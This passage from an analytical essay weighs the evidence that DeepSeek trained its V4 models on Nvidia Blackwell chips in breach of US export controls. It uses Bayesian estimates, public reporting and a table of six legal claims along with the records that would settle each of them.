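DeepSeek named the chips it used for V3 but has been less open about V4. When it previewed the models, it did not specify whether it had trained them on Nvidia chips, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. The newsletter writer zerofuturetech notes in *DeepSeek V4* that the technical paper does not name the hardware used for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, but describes tests on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), cites the manual for cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of mathematical routines for its chips. DeepSeek's engineers therefore probably worked with some generation of Nvidia hardware, which hardly anyone doubts.

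Huawei disclosed more, announcing hours after the preview that its Ascend chips had done part of V4-Flash's training. This is compatible with the Blackwell trace if DeepSeek started training the model on Blackwells and used Ascends for a later stage. The Shenzhen government claims that a Huawei-led team later post-trained V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). That was a separate project on a finished model, so it is not evidence about DeepSeek's own training.

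The move to Huawei chips also appears to have been difficult. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates an article by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which attributed the models' delay partly to moving the training software from Nvidia to Ascend and described a serious training failure in mid-2025. Such difficulties would have given DeepSeek a strong reason to look for newer Nvidia chips, in China or abroad. If Huawei's announcement were twice as probable without Blackwell chips as with them, the probability of the no-Blackwell explanation would rise from 0.2% to 0.4%.

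DeepSeek's silence about the Blackwell reports is harder to interpret. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2025 that if DeepSeek admitted to using H100s in its data centre, it would be "confessing to activity illegal under U.S. law". The same would be true if it admitted to using Blackwells in China, so its silence is unsurprising.

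If the chips were abroad, DeepSeek could have said so at little legal risk. It might still have kept quiet to protect the company that rented them out, or because Beijing was pressing Chinese firms to buy domestic chips. Suppose the probability of silence was 90% if the chips were in China, 75% if they were abroad and 50% if DeepSeek had no Blackwell chips. Its silence would then raise the probability that the chips were in China from 83% to 86%.

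### What officials have done

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List by June 2026, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. According to *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List* (Morales, 2026), the ground was support for China's military and intelligence operations. That accusation could be true even if DeepSeek had never obtained a Blackwell chip. Adding the panel's approval to the calculation would also risk counting the same intelligence twice, since its members may have read what the unnamed official had read. The delay doesn't count in DeepSeek's favour either, because the reported reason was diplomatic. Restrictions on the company were still in dispute on 20 October, when China Daily published *China opposes US restrictions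 on DeepSeek* (2026).

Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that on 23 November, after DePue's report came out, the Commerce Department added seven firms in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, including Megaspeed and a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Alibaba denied that it had diverted restricted chips. DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, was not among the seven. The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, seven months after the release of V4, so it does not determine whether anyone needed a licence for chips that DeepSeek may have rented in 2025.

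### The six claims

Even a 96% probability would be for the claim that DeepSeek used Blackwells where the rules did not allow them, which is only part of an accusation. The table shows how the six claims behind any accusation of unlicensed transfer apply to this case.

| Claim | State of the evidence in late 2026 | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek used a controlled chip | Nearly certain for V4-Flash's starting values; probable for the training | DeepSeek's training logs |
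| The chip was in a forbidden place or with a forbidden user | Unproved | Serial numbers from DeepSeek's data centre, or bills from one abroad |
| No licence covered it | Nearly certain if it was in China; open if it was abroad | The exporter's licence file, and contracts showing whom the chips were for |
| DeepSeek handled the chip | Use is nearly certain; a purchase is unproved | Invoices and bank transfers |
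| DeepSeek knew about the breach | Unproved, though likely if it kept Blackwells in China | Messages with the supplier |
| A government directed the transfer or was meant to benefit | Unproved | An order, a contract, or a grant tied to the chips |

Some licensing records are already public. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* reports that on 19 November lawmakers released confidential figures showing that the Commerce Department had approved more than 800,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies in 2026, up to 11 May. The chips were H200s and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. The absence of Blackwells fits the official's remark, in the Reuters report republished by Citizen Digital, that "we're not shipping Blackwells to China". But the figures cover only 2026, and DeepSeek probably had its chips before then. The full licensing file for 2025 would fill that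 gap.

A new record would help most with the second claim. If a verified serial number from DeepSeek's own data centre were 200 times as likely if the company had chips in China as if it had them only abroad, it would raise even the cautious estimate of 62% to 99.7%. A rental contract from Malaysia would be much less decisive, because a company that rents chips in Johor may also keep smuggled ones in Inner Mongolia. If such a contract were five times as likely if the company had chips only abroad, the 83% estimate would fall to 50%.

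Bills would be better evidence than a contract, because they show how many chips DeepSeek used and for how long. By DePue's best estimates, V4-Pro took about 2,250 chips running for 75 days, or roughly 4 million chip-hours, and V4-Flash took about 1.5 million chip-hours. Bills for 5.5 million Blackwell hours outside China, dated before April 2026, would account for both models, while bills for only 200,000 hours would leave nearly all of the training unexplained.
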